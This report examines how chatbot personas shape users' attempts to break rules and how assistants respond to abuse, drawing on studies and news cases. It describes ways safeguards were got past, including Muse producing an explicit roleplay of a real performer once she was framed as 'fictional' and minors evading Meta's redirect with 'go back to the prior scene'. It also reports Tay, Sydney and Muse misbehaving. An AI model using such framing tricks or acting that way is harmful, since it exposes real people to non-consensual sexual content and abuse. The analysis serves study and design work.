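Meta now has the most permissive policy of the large general-purpose products described here. In September 2026 it launched Muse, a personal agent that can carry out tasks over long periods. Muse is for people aged 18 and over, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Users can name the agent, create its avatar and set how it communicates, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), so they control much of its persona.

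In October a reporter for *WIRED* got Muse to write explicit sexual messages. Meta replied that adults can choose to have adult conversations (林, 2026, *Muse成人對話引爭議，Meta區分私密聊天與社群推廣*). Adult performers objected that Meta restricted their Instagram accounts for much milder content (Loupia, 2026, *Meta autorise son IA à envoyer des sextos*). Meta answered that a private conversation with an AI differs from promoting a service in public. Muse's terms prohibit intimate images made without consent and any sexual exploitation of minors.

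Vanniall, an adult performer, then tested whether Muse would stop a fan who ignored her limits. Cole (2026) reported the results for 404 Media in November, in *No One Is Like This*. Vanniall posed as a fan who wanted to practise meeting her at a convention, and Muse agreed to play her. When she told it the character should never say no, it refused. She then suggested that it look up Vanniall's work and let the character consent on that basis. It refused again, replying, "Her work boundaries aren't personal consent to this roleplay."

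But Muse would play a "fictional" woman who was identical to Vanniall. With light prompting, it created an explicit roleplay in which the character agreed to every advance and escalated it. One scene resembled a real incident at a convention, where a drunken fan tried to pull Vanniall toward the bathrooms.

The test shows that the rule was easy to evade, because a user could call the character fictional while she still depicted the same real person. A better rule would apply whenever the character is recognizably a real person, whatever the user calls her. Vanniall was looking for failures, so the test doesn't show how often ordinary users get this result. It also doesn't show that rehearsing such a scene makes a fan more likely to ignore a real woman's refusal, although that worry is understandable.

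The order of a chatbot's responses matters most for boundary testing. Muse refused twice and then gave the user nearly everything she had asked for, which teaches users to keep pushing after a refusal. Meta's earlier assistant had a similar weakness, according to TechSpot. It sometimes redirected underage users to innocent topics such as building a snowman, but they could easily get past this by telling it to "go back to the prior scene." Meta's written guidance was also at fault. A spokesman told Reuters that the company's policies prohibit sexualized roleplay between adults and minors, but admitted that examples in an internal document contradicted them. Meta removed the examples after Reuters asked about them, Common Dreams reports.

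### Laws on companions, disclosure and minors

The law limits these choices, mainly to protect minors and to stop chatbots passing as people. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires the operator of a companion chatbot to disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. SB 243 doesn't cover bots used only for customer service, which would normally exclude a bank's assistant.

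New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours in a long one. Both states also require companion operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

The European Union's AI Act applies more widely, to customer-service assistants as well as companions. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious from context. China's internet regulator published draft rules for humanlike AI services in December 2025. The draft called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a guardian's consent before a minor could use an emotional companion.

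These disclosure rules still let a company give its assistant a first name and a warm manner, and they probably don't cancel the effects of such a persona. Participants in an experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues knew they were talking to an AI, but humanlike design still made it seem more human to them.

### Choosing a rule

No study here randomly assigned users to different rules about flirtation and measured how they then behaved, so the claims below about each rule's effects are inferences from the cases above.

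Under a **refuse-and-redirect** rule, the assistant briefly says that it doesn't do sexual or romantic conversation, then returns to the task. This suits most general assistants because users lose nothing they came for. The main risk is that some people treat a refusal as a challenge, as Character.AI's users did with the filters. But those users wanted something the platform seemed to offer, and people who come to change a delivery address have less reason to persist.

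Enforcing the rule consistently probably matters more than enforcing it severely. If each rewording has a 5% chance of getting past the rule and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰), so an assistant that usually refuses can still reward persistence. The rule should also hold when the user changes the framing, so that saying "it's only a story" doesn't reopen a conversation the assistant has just closed. An operator who wants to allow love stories that don't involve the assistant should say so in the rule. Otherwise the assistant may refuse and annoy a novelist who wasn't flirting with it.

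**The assistant should answer warmly without reciprocating.** If a user says "I think I love you", it might reply, "That's kind of you. I'm an AI, so I can't be a partner, but I'm happy to keep helping with your CV." Many such remarks are jokes or thanks, and a friendly answer avoids treating a harmless user as a harasser.

Someone hoping for a response may take a warm refusal as encouragement. Replies that imply feelings, such as "you're making me blush", seem especially likely to invite another attempt, because they suggest the advance had an effect. A designer can make the refusal kind without implying feelings, which is roughly what OpenAI promises for teenagers. If the user persists, a plainer refusal makes the limit clearer.

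**Allowing erotic roleplay for verified adults** removes the reason for much of the probing, since they no longer need a trick to get it. But users then test the limits that remain. Teenagers may try to pass as adults, and adults may try for scenes that are still forbidden, as Vanniall did with Muse. Adults whom the age check mistakes for minors may also get angry with the assistant.

Allowing sexual content can also change who uses an assistant. In an invented example, 500 of its 10,000 users keep trying to get sexual content from it. The company then allows such content for adults, and 400 of the 500 stop. But the new feature attracts 5,000 more users, and 10% of them test the remaining limits. The number of people testing limits rises from 500 to 600, so the staff who review conversations have more work, even though the share of users testing limits falls from 5% to 4%.

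A company with no particular reason to offer sexual roleplay should choose one of the rules that exclude it. For a general assistant, it seems best to answer warmly at first and then refuse plainly. A companion company should decide whether to offer sexual roleplay before launch. Replika removed a feature that users had built relationships around, and Character.AI's users found romantic characters but also a filter that blocked romance. A companion that offers romance should wait until the user chooses it, so that people who want a friend don't have to fend off advances.

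## Does a persona invite attempts to break the rules?

Nobody appears to have tested whether a more humanlike persona draws more attempts to break a chatbot's rules. Studies of people's motives suggest that a persona can affect some of these attempts, especially when users are playing with a character or want to know whether it can really think. Much of the rest would probably happen without a persona. The two most famous cases, Microsoft's Tay and Sydney, both involved humanlike chatbots, but novelty and publicity explain at least as much of what happened as the personas do.

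### How common it is, and what people want

Trying to get past a chatbot's refusal is fairly common. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened 3,270 adults in the United Kingdom in the summer of 2024 and surveyed 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. About 28% had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had refused, and half of those had done so several times. Some of these attempts are milder than adversarial probing, because rewording a harmless request that the chatbot had misread would also count.

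Refusals may prompt many of these attempts. Only 351 people said a chatbot had ever refused them a task, and 231 had tried to get the answer anyway, about two-thirds as many. But people who go looking for a chatbot's limits also run into more refusals, so the survey can't show how many fewer attempts people would make with a less restrictive chatbot.

Almost equal numbers of people wanted to explore the chatbot's abilities and limits (129), be entertained (121) or get specific information (120), and 103 people gave more than one reason. The survey listed only these three reasons, though respondents could add their own, so it provides little evidence of how many people acted out of annoyance or to impress their friends. Anyone who wanted dangerous information could also tick "information".

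About 93% of the respondents used ChatGPT, which has no human name or face. So a chatbot doesn't need either for a large minority of its regular users to test it. But ChatGPT does converse fluently, and the survey didn't include a less fluent chatbot for comparison.

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who deliberately tried to make language models fail, ranging from researchers at large technology companies to someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm. Most did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Many also worried about the harm these models could do and wanted the public to see how easily the safeguards failed. Some did it for a living or hoped to.

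Many also mentioned the attention they got online. One had posted ChatGPT's version of a hip-hop song in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw it. That request broke no obvious rule, so people can enjoy getting a strange result and showing it to others even when the result isn't forbidden.

None of the 28 interviewees described any malicious intent. But Inie and colleagues looked for people who shared their results openly, and they acknowledge that participants would be unlikely to confess to anything illegal. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, when ChatGPT was weeks old and curiosity about it was widespread. The interviews help explain why enthusiasts enjoy probing, but they can't show what share of all probing is harmless.

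The interviewees most often described the model as a kind of fortress, with walls to get around, and next most often as an object to push around. Only a few described it as something like a captive or servant. If these metaphors reflect how they thought, most of them were trying to beat a security system rather than provoke a person, and a different name or face would have made little difference to them.

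### Which motives could a persona affect?

Users' curiosity about what a model can do may have little to do with its persona, but a humanlike manner raises the question of whether it can really think. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) quotes a 2001 study by De Angeli, Johnson and Coventry, which found that people tended to dominate chatbots, be rude to them and infer that they were stupid. Jabberwacky's users likewise kept testing how clever it was. A persona that claims to have a home town or a favourite film gives such users more to check.

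Of the motives for trying to break a chatbot's rules, a persona seems most likely to affect play. In *RICoTA*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025) used 609 conversations with Luda, a chatbot with the character of a female college student that became famous in South Korea in early 2021 for seeming so human. Users had posted screenshots of the conversations on a fan forum, and three Korean speakers labelled what each user was apparently trying to do.

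| User's apparent purpose | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Casual conversation, no test | 300 | 49% |
| Testing the technology | 109 | 18% |
| Checking reactions to social issues | 70 | 11% |
| Treating Luda as a dating game or "taming" her | 59 | 10% |
| Hate speech or sexual harassment | 51 | 8% |
| Extracting private information | 20 | 3% |

About half of the conversations, 309 in all, involved a test of some kind. Of these, 59 were attempts to date or tame Luda, which make little sense without a character. Another 109 were technical tests that someone might try on any chatbot. The persona clearly shaped what some users did, but it may not have increased the total number of tests, since a user who tried to tame Luda might have tested a plainer chatbot in some other way.

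As with the Replika screenshots, people chose what to post, so half is probably too high for Luda's conversations in general. The labels are also uncertain, since the annotators' agreement on the purpose of the conversations was only 0.60, where 1 is perfect. When Choi and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the same conversations, its labels matched the human ones only 38% of the time, and it often labeled casual chat as testing. An operator who relies on an AI to count probing could therefore overestimate how much of it a sociable persona attracts.

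On companion services, the persona's effect on rule-testing is hard to separate from the effect of the product's limits. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) reports that Character.AI users test the service's moderation, but the complaints about its filters showed that many users want a romance that the character seemed to promise.

A persona could also affect whether people test a chatbot's rules to impress others. A screenshot of a named character losing its temper is probably more fun to share than a strange answer from a search box. The company's fame may matter more, though, because embarrassing Microsoft impresses more people than embarrassing a small local business.

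Users' grievances usually arise because the assistant refused or misunderstood them, which can happen with any persona. A humanlike persona could make the grievance worse if a refusal sounds like one person's disapproval of another. That would fit the finding that some hostile messages follow a refusal or a lecture, but nobody has shown that humanlike refusals lead to more attempts to get around them.

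People who want harmful output have the least reason to care about the persona, because a chatbot's first name doesn't make the information or text they want more useful.

Some users also test a chatbot to expose it as a machine, a motive that depends directly on how human it seems. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) reports that people do this to social media accounts they suspect are automated. A chatbot with a convincing human persona invites such tests if it hides that it is an AI. If it says it is an AI, these users have nothing to expose, so disclosure should remove this motive even if the chatbot keeps a friendly name and manner.

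### Tay

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline 16 hours later, after users goaded it into posting racist and misogynistic messages. Tay had the profile of an American woman aged 18 to 24. It used slang and emojis, told jokes and asked people to send selfies for it to comment on. Journalists remarked early on that it was readily rude and readily took sides.

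Tay's persona probably influenced what people tried. Users asked what it thought about race and politics, which is a more natural question for a character with opinions than for a weather service. Its apparent age and gender may also have made it a more tempting target, since female chatbots draw more sexual remarks. But Microsoft didn't release a male or machinelike Tay for comparison, so we can't tell how much these traits mattered.

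The best comparison is XiaoIce, the Chinese chatbot whose technology Microsoft used for Tay. XiaoIce was also designed to be humanlike. It expressed clear opinions, was often capricious and sometimes resisted the person it was talking to. By 2016 it had 20 million registered users, according to Neff and Nagy, while Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) put its audience at 40 million people. It seems to have fared well, and some users told it that they loved it.

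So a humanlike persona isn't enough to cause what happened to Tay. Tay's persona may still have contributed, though, because almost everything else about the two chatbots differed. Santa Clara University cites the journalist Peter Bright, who pointed out that XiaoIce operated in a very different environment. Its platforms were less public than Twitter, which already had a serious harassment problem.

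The abuse of Tay was also partly organized. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of users, and reporters traced much of it to the message boards 4chan and 8chan, where people shared screenshots of their conversations with Tay. Because Tay learned from users and posted in public, anyone who provoked it could show the result to a large audience. It insulted Zoe Quinn, a game designer who had already been the target of a harassment campaign. Users who provoke an assistant in a private customer service chat have a much smaller audience.

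Tay lasted less than a day, too short a time for its novelty to wear off, so the effects of novelty and persona can't be separated. Both Tay and XiaoIce were humanlike, so Tay's public setting and organized users explain more of the difference between the two cases than humanness does.

Neff and Nagy studied how people saw Tay by reading 1,000 tweets about it, each from a different user. Some treated Tay as a victim, a naive newcomer whom Twitter had corrupted. Others treated it as a threat and compared it to murderous machines from science fiction. The first reaction suggests that people can sympathize with a humanlike persona even after it has behaved terribly.

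But the people commenting on Tay weren't necessarily the ones who had provoked it. Tay was also offline for nearly all of the two weeks the tweets covered, so many of them were probably reactions to the news. Like condemnations of robot mistreatment, the tweets are evidence of what onlookers thought, not of what the people responsible wanted.

### Sydney

Sydney was the codename of a chat feature that Microsoft began testing in India in late 2020. In February 2023 the company released a new version in its Bing search engine to a limited group of testers. The chatbot introduced itself as Bing, used emojis and talked about its feelings. In some long conversations, though, it called itself Sydney and became hostile or declared its love for the user. Microsoft therefore hadn't intended much of what people now remember as Sydney's persona.

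Roose (2023) describes the most famous of these conversations in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*. He spent two hours pushing the chatbot to see what it was allowed to say, and early on he asked for its codename and instructions, both of which had already appeared online. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, had been trying to reproduce stories about Sydney that were already going around. By 16 February, Axios' *Tech gurus call AI frightening, mind-blowing* (2023) was reporting on both men's conversations, so many more people learned that there was a strange character to find.

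Publicity clearly drove Thompson's probing and at least influenced Roose's. Both were also technology writers with a professional reason to look for something surprising, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what ordinary users would do.

Sydney's earlier tests provide a rough comparison, because they ran for months without attracting much attention. Fortune (2023) found a post from 23 November 2022 in which a user in India complained that the chatbot had told her she was "irrelevant and doomed". Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*, quotes a Microsoft executive as saying Sydney had run "in several markets for a year with no one complaining". He later admitted his team had missed some cases.

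The comparison makes publicity a likely cause of the surge in interest, but it doesn't rule out the persona. Microsoft says the early tests used earlier models, so the chatbot, and possibly its persona, had changed along with the publicity. Complaints are also a poor measure of probing, since people who provoke a chatbot for fun have no reason to complain when they succeed.

Even after the launch, conversations like Roose's were unusual. In its blog series *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft thanked users who were testing the chatbot's limits and mentioned a few two-hour sessions. In a later post, it reported that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages and announced a limit of five exchanges per conversation. The 1% figure doesn't measure how common probing was, because some long conversations were innocent and a user can ask for a secret codename in a single message. Microsoft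 also reported that many users asked for longer conversations back, and they may have had ordinary uses for them.

Two features of the persona may still have encouraged people. The chatbot had a confidential name, which gave users a secret to extract. Operators can avoid this by not giving their assistants confidential names. The chatbot also told Roose that people who tried to trick it made it sad and angry, and he responded by asking for an example. If it had simply said it couldn't help, he would have had less to ask about. A persona that expresses feelings may prolong probing that started for another reason, though one journalist's conversation is weak evidence.

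### More attempts, or more successful ones?

The recent data don't show whether users try to break a chatbot's rules more often when its persona is more humanlike. Grosse and Ebert didn't compare personas, and Choi and colleagues studied only one chatbot, Luda. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned users to a more or less humanlike persona and counted their attempts.

In Zeng and colleagues' logs, users most often tried to break the rules in their opening messages, before the chatbot had replied with any warmth or irritated them. This is a reason to doubt that a chatbot's manner provokes most attempts. Its name, picture or reputation could still have prompted them, as could a previous conversation with it.

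Comparing the logs of two existing products wouldn't answer the question either, because their users may differ. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 32% of the men and 16% of the women had tried to get past a refusal, although gender didn't predict such attempts in a further analysis.

How often people try to break a chatbot's rules is a separate question from how often they succeed, which depends on how reliably the underlying model follows its rules as well as on the persona. The two are easy to confuse because people mostly share the attempts that work. Suppose 1,000 people probe each of two chatbots, and 10 get a shocking reply from one and 30 from the other. Anyone judging by the screenshots would think the second chatbot attracted three times as much probing, even though the same number of people probed each.

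## Choosing how the assistant responds to abuse

Any persona will draw some abuse, so a company also has to decide how its assistant responds. A short, polite refusal is the best-supported reply, but most of that support comes from people who rated replies to someone else's abuse. There is very little evidence on which replies make users stop.

### Approval, emotion and abuse

In *#MeToo*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2018) audited how chatbots replied to sexual harassment. They based 35 prompts on what real customers had said to a chatbot, ranging from questions about its gender to sexual insults and demands. They sent these to four commercial voice assistants, including Alexa and Siri, and to scripted chatbots, chatbots trained on conversation data and adult chatbots built for sexual talk. They sorted the 689 replies by type, but did not test how users would react to them.

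For *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, the same researchers collected 2,441 replies in 2018 and had 472 online workers rate them. Each rater saw a harassing message with four replies and scored how acceptable each reply would be in a workplace.

| Type of reply | Average rating (0–1) |
|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.480 |
| No answer | 0.445 |
| Joke | 0.429 |
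| "I don't know" | 0.429 |
| Telling the user off | 0.423 |
| Changing the subject | 0.414 |
| Playing along | 0.408 |
| Humorous refusal | 0.406 |
| Avoiding a direct answer | 0.401 |
| Search results | 0.391 |
| Flirting | 0.344 |
| Insulting the user back | 0.341 |

Raters disagreed widely about every type of reply, so the small gaps in the middle of the table mean little. The researchers excluded raters who mostly gave high ratings to the adult chatbots' sexual replies, which probably lowered the score for flirting.

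The 2019 paper also describes an experiment in which Chin and Yi compared agents that avoided the abuse, responded with empathy or counterattacked, and recorded how users felt afterwards. They thought an emotion such as guilt might eventually stop the abuse. But they had told participants to abuse the agent, so participants may have felt less guilty than people who choose to do it, and the experiment couldn't show whether guilt would have made them stop.

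Only Brendel, Greve and colleagues (2020), in *You are an Idiot!*, counted abuse. They asked 169 people, nearly all from Germany, to book a tyre change with a chatbot called Gerd Müller, which had a photo of a man. The chatbot first offered a slot more than a year away, on a Sunday, an hour before midnight. It then rejected the time the user suggested before offering a sensible one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three styles.

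| Style | How the chatbot asked for another time | Abusive users | Frustration score | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | Asked politely | 0% | 3.81 | 4.52 |
| Victim | Apologized at length, then asked | 17% | 3.72 | 4.83 |
| Persecutor | Blamed the user, then demanded one | 38% | 4.15 | 3.17 |

The groups differed significantly in abuse but not in frustration. So a chatbot's manner seems to affect whether frustrated people become abusive, even when it makes the same mistakes.

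The 38% is the share of users whom one of the researchers judged abusive, not just those who swore. Sarcasm, irony and deliberate capitals counted as well as insults. The difference between the victim and the persecutor is also less certain than the paper reports. The paper puts the probability of such a gap arising by chance alone at less than one in a thousand, but its percentages imply about one in fifty.

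The chatbot in this experiment was also responding to a declined appointment, not to an insult. The results therefore show which manner prevents abuse after a mistake, but not which reply stops a user who is already being abusive.

### Ignoring, deflecting and joking

The mildest response is to ignore the abuse. Commercial assistants in the 2018 audit often came close to this by giving no answer, saying they didn't understand or displaying search results. Raters found silence fairly acceptable, but silence from a text assistant today would look like a fault. It is better to ignore the insult and answer the request. If a customer writes, "Where's my parcel, you useless bot?", the assistant can report where the parcel is. This should suit people who are angry about a mistake, because it deals with the cause of their anger.

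Deflecting, or avoiding a direct answer, scored only 0.401 overall, but it was the highest-rated reply to sexual demands, at 0.483. Raters aged 18 to 24 liked it less than older raters did.

Jokes are riskier. Raters aged 45 and over scored them 0.308, compared with about 0.43 to 0.45 from the younger groups, although only 190 raters supplied usable information about themselves. Jokes were rated well after questions about the chatbot's gender or sexuality and poorly after sexual comments. None of the systems joked after a sexual insult, so the ratings don't cover that case. A company that doesn't know its users' ages or moods has little to gain from jokes.

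A chatbot's replies can also seem flirtatious by accident. Cercas Curry and Rieser trained a chatbot on conversations with the profanity filtered out, and people could still read many of its replies as flirtatious. When a user told it, "I love watching porn," it replied, "Please tell me more about that!" The same reply would be fine if the user had mentioned gardening. A sociable persona that routinely asks follow-up questions could easily make this mistake, so its designers should test it on sexual remarks as well as ordinary ones. UNESCO's objection to submissive replies applies here too, especially if the persona is female.

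### Showing hurt

An assistant could instead reply that an insult was hurtful, but this is itself a humanlike cue because it suggests that the assistant has feelings. A company might choose a machine name and a neutral tone to make its assistant seem less human, then make it seem more human just when a user becomes abusive. If only the humanlike persona in a comparison expressed hurt, the personas would also differ in how they respond to abuse, which would make it hard to isolate the effect of how human they seem at the start.

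Expressing hurt, like showing other feelings, could protect the assistant or provoke more abuse. Cercas Curry and Rieser cite research in which people were less aggressive toward a robot that had been given human traits to make them empathize with it. But in the 2020 experiment, the victim style drew more abuse than the helper style.

Calling the chatbot a "victim" makes that result look like stronger evidence against showing hurt than it is. The chatbot mostly apologized, with remarks such as "Sadly, I still make many mistakes," and never claimed that anyone had upset it. Users didn't rate it as significantly more human than the helper, but the humanness ratings wouldn't settle the matter because they covered whether the chatbot seemed competent, polite and appealing, which could all describe a good website. The repeated apologies may have drawn attention to the mistakes and invited sarcastic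 agreement.

Users gave Li and colleagues' failing chatbot more comfort when it used emotional language, which seems to conflict with the 2020 result. Both results can be true if emotional apologies make the typical user kinder but give a few people something to mock.

Having the assistant claim to be hurt also raises a problem of honesty, because the company can't verify the claim. The assistant can show empathy for the user without making claims about itself, for instance by saying "That's the second time this has gone wrong, so let me check it properly." After a mistake, the helper style's brisk politeness looks safest.

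### Stating a limit

Both men and women, and every age group, gave polite refusals the highest average rating. Polite refusal ranked first as a reply to sexual comments, sexual insults and questions about gender, and second as a reply to sexual demands. But polite refusals made up only about 6% of the replies in the 2018 audit. In the 2019 study, Alexa politely refused 2% of the time, Microsoft's Cortana 17%, and the highest-rated system, a language-learning chatbot called Alley, 31%.

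The example reply in both papers, "That is not something I feel compelled to answer," is rather stiff. A current assistant could say, "I won't respond to that, but I can still help with your refund." This tells the user what the assistant will do and makes it easy to return to the task.

Telling the user off goes further because it passes judgement on them. Raters liked it more after sexual insults, where it scored 0.453 and ranked third. But the category is mixed, and one of its examples, "It's about time you showed some interest in my feelings," expresses hurt as much as disapproval.

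Evidence is mixed on whether telling people off reduces abuse. Cercas Curry and Rieser cite a 2011 study in which it did not reduce abuse of animated characters in education, and a 2017 study in which it did reduce hate speech on Twitter. The results probably differ because other people can see a rebuke on Twitter, while someone alone with a chatbot isn't embarrassed in front of anyone. Most deployed assistants talk to people in private, so their situation is closer to that of the 2011 study. Scolding could also increase abuse, since some hostile messages come after a lecture from the assistant.

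There is almost no reason to have an assistant insult the user back. Raters scored this response lowest, and the persecutor style drew the most abuse even though it was only rude. Some chatbots trained on conversation data repeated users' insults back to them.

### Warning the user and ending the conversation

A warning tells the user what will happen if the abuse continues. None of the four studies tested one, but it seems fair to give people a chance to stop before they lose something. The assistant has to follow through, since a threat it never carries out would give users a new limit to test.

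Slightly more evidence supports ending the conversation. Cercas Curry and Rieser cite a 2018 study in which disengaging reduced aggression toward a robot. But ending the conversation may also provoke abuse, since a visitor insulted the robot in the cathedral just after it had done so.

The best-known chatbot example comes from Anthropic, which announced in August 2025 that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could end conversations in its consumer apps in extreme cases of persistent harm or abuse (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset*, 2025). The company developed the feature mainly as part of its research on whether AI systems have welfare, meaning interests that people could harm.

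Claude ends a conversation as a last resort, after refusing and trying to redirect the user, or when the user asks it to. The user can't continue that conversation but can immediately start another one or branch from an earlier message. According to *Claude Models Can Now End Conversations in Extreme Cases, Says Anthropic*, Claude doesn't end a conversation if there are signs of self-harm or urgent danger. Any company that lets its chatbot end conversations should make the same exception, since people in a crisis may well be abusive.

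Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the feature reduces abuse. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, notes that the company has published no figures on how often Claude uses it. Users can start a new conversation at once, so the feature interrupts abuse but doesn't prevent more. An interruption may be enough to stop someone who has lost their temper, but someone who provokes chatbots for fun may treat being cut off as a win. In The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, a reporter tried to trigger the feature and failed, so the new limit itself prompted at least one person to test it.

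For a bank or a shop, ending the chat can also leave a customer's problem unsolved. Transferring the customer to a human agent avoids this, but the agent may then receive the abuse. The company could instead offer a callback or a form, which gives the customer time to calm down.

### Restricting the account

The firmest response is to limit or close the user's account. Mistakes here also do the most damage, because someone could lose access to a service they need.

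Even a fairly accurate detector would wrongly flag many people if few users are persistently abusive. Suppose 100 of a company's 10,000 users are persistently abusive, and its software correctly flags 90 of them. If it also flags 1% of the other 9,900, that adds 99 people, so more than half of the flagged users were flagged by mistake. Searching for swear words would probably do far worse, since most swearing in chat logs isn't aimed at the assistant. A person should therefore read the conversations before the company restricts anyone.

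### Anthropic's rule against cruelty

In 2026 Anthropic went beyond ending conversations and prohibited some abuse. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced the change on 8 October, and the change took effect on 12 November. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The rule comes at the end of a list that mostly concerns harm to people, such as harassment and the promotion of self-harm.

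According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, the company said the ban applies only in extreme cases, where users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". The ban exempts ordinary frustration, pushback, dark themes in creative work, and model testing and research, so swearing at Claude over a broken program doesn't violate it. The testing exemption doesn't permit all adversarial probing, because a separate part of the policy bans getting around the model's restrictions without Anthropic's permission.

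Claude's ability to end conversations is still the main means of enforcement. Sood (2026) notes in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the rule doesn't explicitly mention banning users. However, the policy as a whole lets Anthropic warn users who break it, or limit, suspend or terminate their access.

The policy also covers people who use other companies' products built on Claude. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* describes conversation-ending as the main response on Anthropic's own Claude.ai and Claude Code. A company that builds an assistant on Claude shouldn't assume that the assistant will end abusive conversations without further work.

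The case for the rule is that it forbids only cruelty that serves no purpose, since people can still complain, write horror and do research. If there is a small chance that such cruelty harms the model or coarsens the person doing it, that may be reason enough to forbid it. Jackson Stakeman, a manager at an AI services company, made a related argument that does not depend on whether AI is conscious. In The Express Tribune's *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (2026), he called AI systems a mirror that reflects "what we put in, at scale", and said this was reason enough for the policy.

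IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) reports critics' warnings that the rule encourages people to treat machines as though they had human feelings. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had argued in an essay the month before that AIs do not feel or suffer, and that giving moral protections to a technology that may become far more capable than people is "a recipe for disaster". The two sides disagree partly about whether the rule will remain a harmless term of service or become a first step toward rights for AI.

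IBTimes UK also raises the problem of borderline cases. A grieving person might say vicious things to a chatbot for an hour, for a purpose nobody else could discern. Since Claude is the one that ends the conversation, it is usually the first to judge the user's purpose.

A rule like this may also make the assistant seem more humanlike, because forbidding cruelty to something suggests that it can suffer. If so, the rule could discourage some users from abusing the assistant but make it a more interesting target for others, as an expression of hurt could. Nobody appears to have tested this.

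### Whom does the abuse harm?

*Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (SmarterArticles, 2026) suggests that the ban might protect Claude, the user, or other people. A company needs some view of whom abuse harms before deciding how firmly to respond, because abuse that harms nobody hardly justifies closing an account.

The possible harm to the machine is the least certain. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain about Claude's moral status and presents the conversation-ending feature as a precaution with little downside, in case model welfare is possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that the company doesn't know whether its models are conscious but is open to the idea. Goa reports that one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, produced an estimate of 15–20% for the probability that it is conscious. This estimate is weak evidence because training shapes how a model describes itself.

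An incident in September 2026 shows how easily a chatbot's expressions of distress affect people. A project called the AI Torture Chamber altered the internal activity of Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, until it produced sentences such as "I feel like I'm drowning, and I can't catch my breath." The outputs spread widely online, and people demanded that the project shut down. The project made these changes to produce distressed text, so the text alone can't show whether the model felt anything.

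The second possibility is spillover, in which people who abuse machines come to treat other people worse. Cercas Curry and Rieser argue that this is a reason to discourage abuse, but they didn't test whether it happens. They cite research on violent video games, reports of children learning bad manners from voice assistants, and *The Media Equation*. The book is poor support because it describes people carrying social habits over to machines, and spillover would have to run from machines to people. The research on games concerns pretend violence, usually within a story, and the reports about children are anecdotes.

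Strait and colleagues' finding about people who abused robots on Twitter fits the idea that abuse of robots spills over to people, but it fits equally well with those users being hostile in general. A better test would randomly assign people to an assistant that tolerates insults or one that objects to them, then observe how they treat a person. If the two groups behaved alike, a company would have less reason to use its assistant to teach manners.

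Abuse can also harm people who witness it, even if the machine feels nothing. Employees who review conversations have to read the slurs and threats, and children may overhear a parent shouting at a smart speaker. The four studies of replies didn't measure this harm. A company can still reduce it cheaply, for example by hiding the worst messages from reviewers until they choose to see them.

Rudeness might also harm the user by making the assistant's answers worse, but the evidence conflicts. According to EconoTimes, a 2024 paper by Ziqi Yin and colleagues found that impolite prompts often lowered performance on tasks in English, Chinese and Japanese, but extra courtesy didn't reliably raise it. In 2025 Om Dobariya and Akhil Kumar found the opposite with ChatGPT-4o, which answered 84.8% of multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompts were very rude and 80.8% when they were very polite.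 The test had only 50 questions, so the difference is two correct answers. Both studies also used models that are now old. A company shouldn't tell its customers that politeness will get them better answers unless it has checked this on its own assistant.

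## Testing a persona on real users

There is no published trial of this kind on a current language model, so a company that wants to know how its own users would react has to run one itself. The design is simple, but most trials need thousands of users because so few people abuse a chatbot.

### A trial to copy

The best example to follow is a trial by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*. In December 2025 they randomly assigned 9,586 new users of Agnes AI, a general assistant made in Singapore, to one of two personas for 18 days. One persona was warm, empathetic and engaging, and the other was concise, neutral and focused on the task. Both ran on the same language model with different written instructions. The researchers checked that the two groups had used the service similarly beforehand. They also classified what each user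 wanted, based on the user's opening message, written before the persona had replied.

People whose assistant had the warm persona exchanged 24.2% more rounds of messages with it. In later use, sessions for socializing, a category that includes roleplay, increased the most, by 49.4%.

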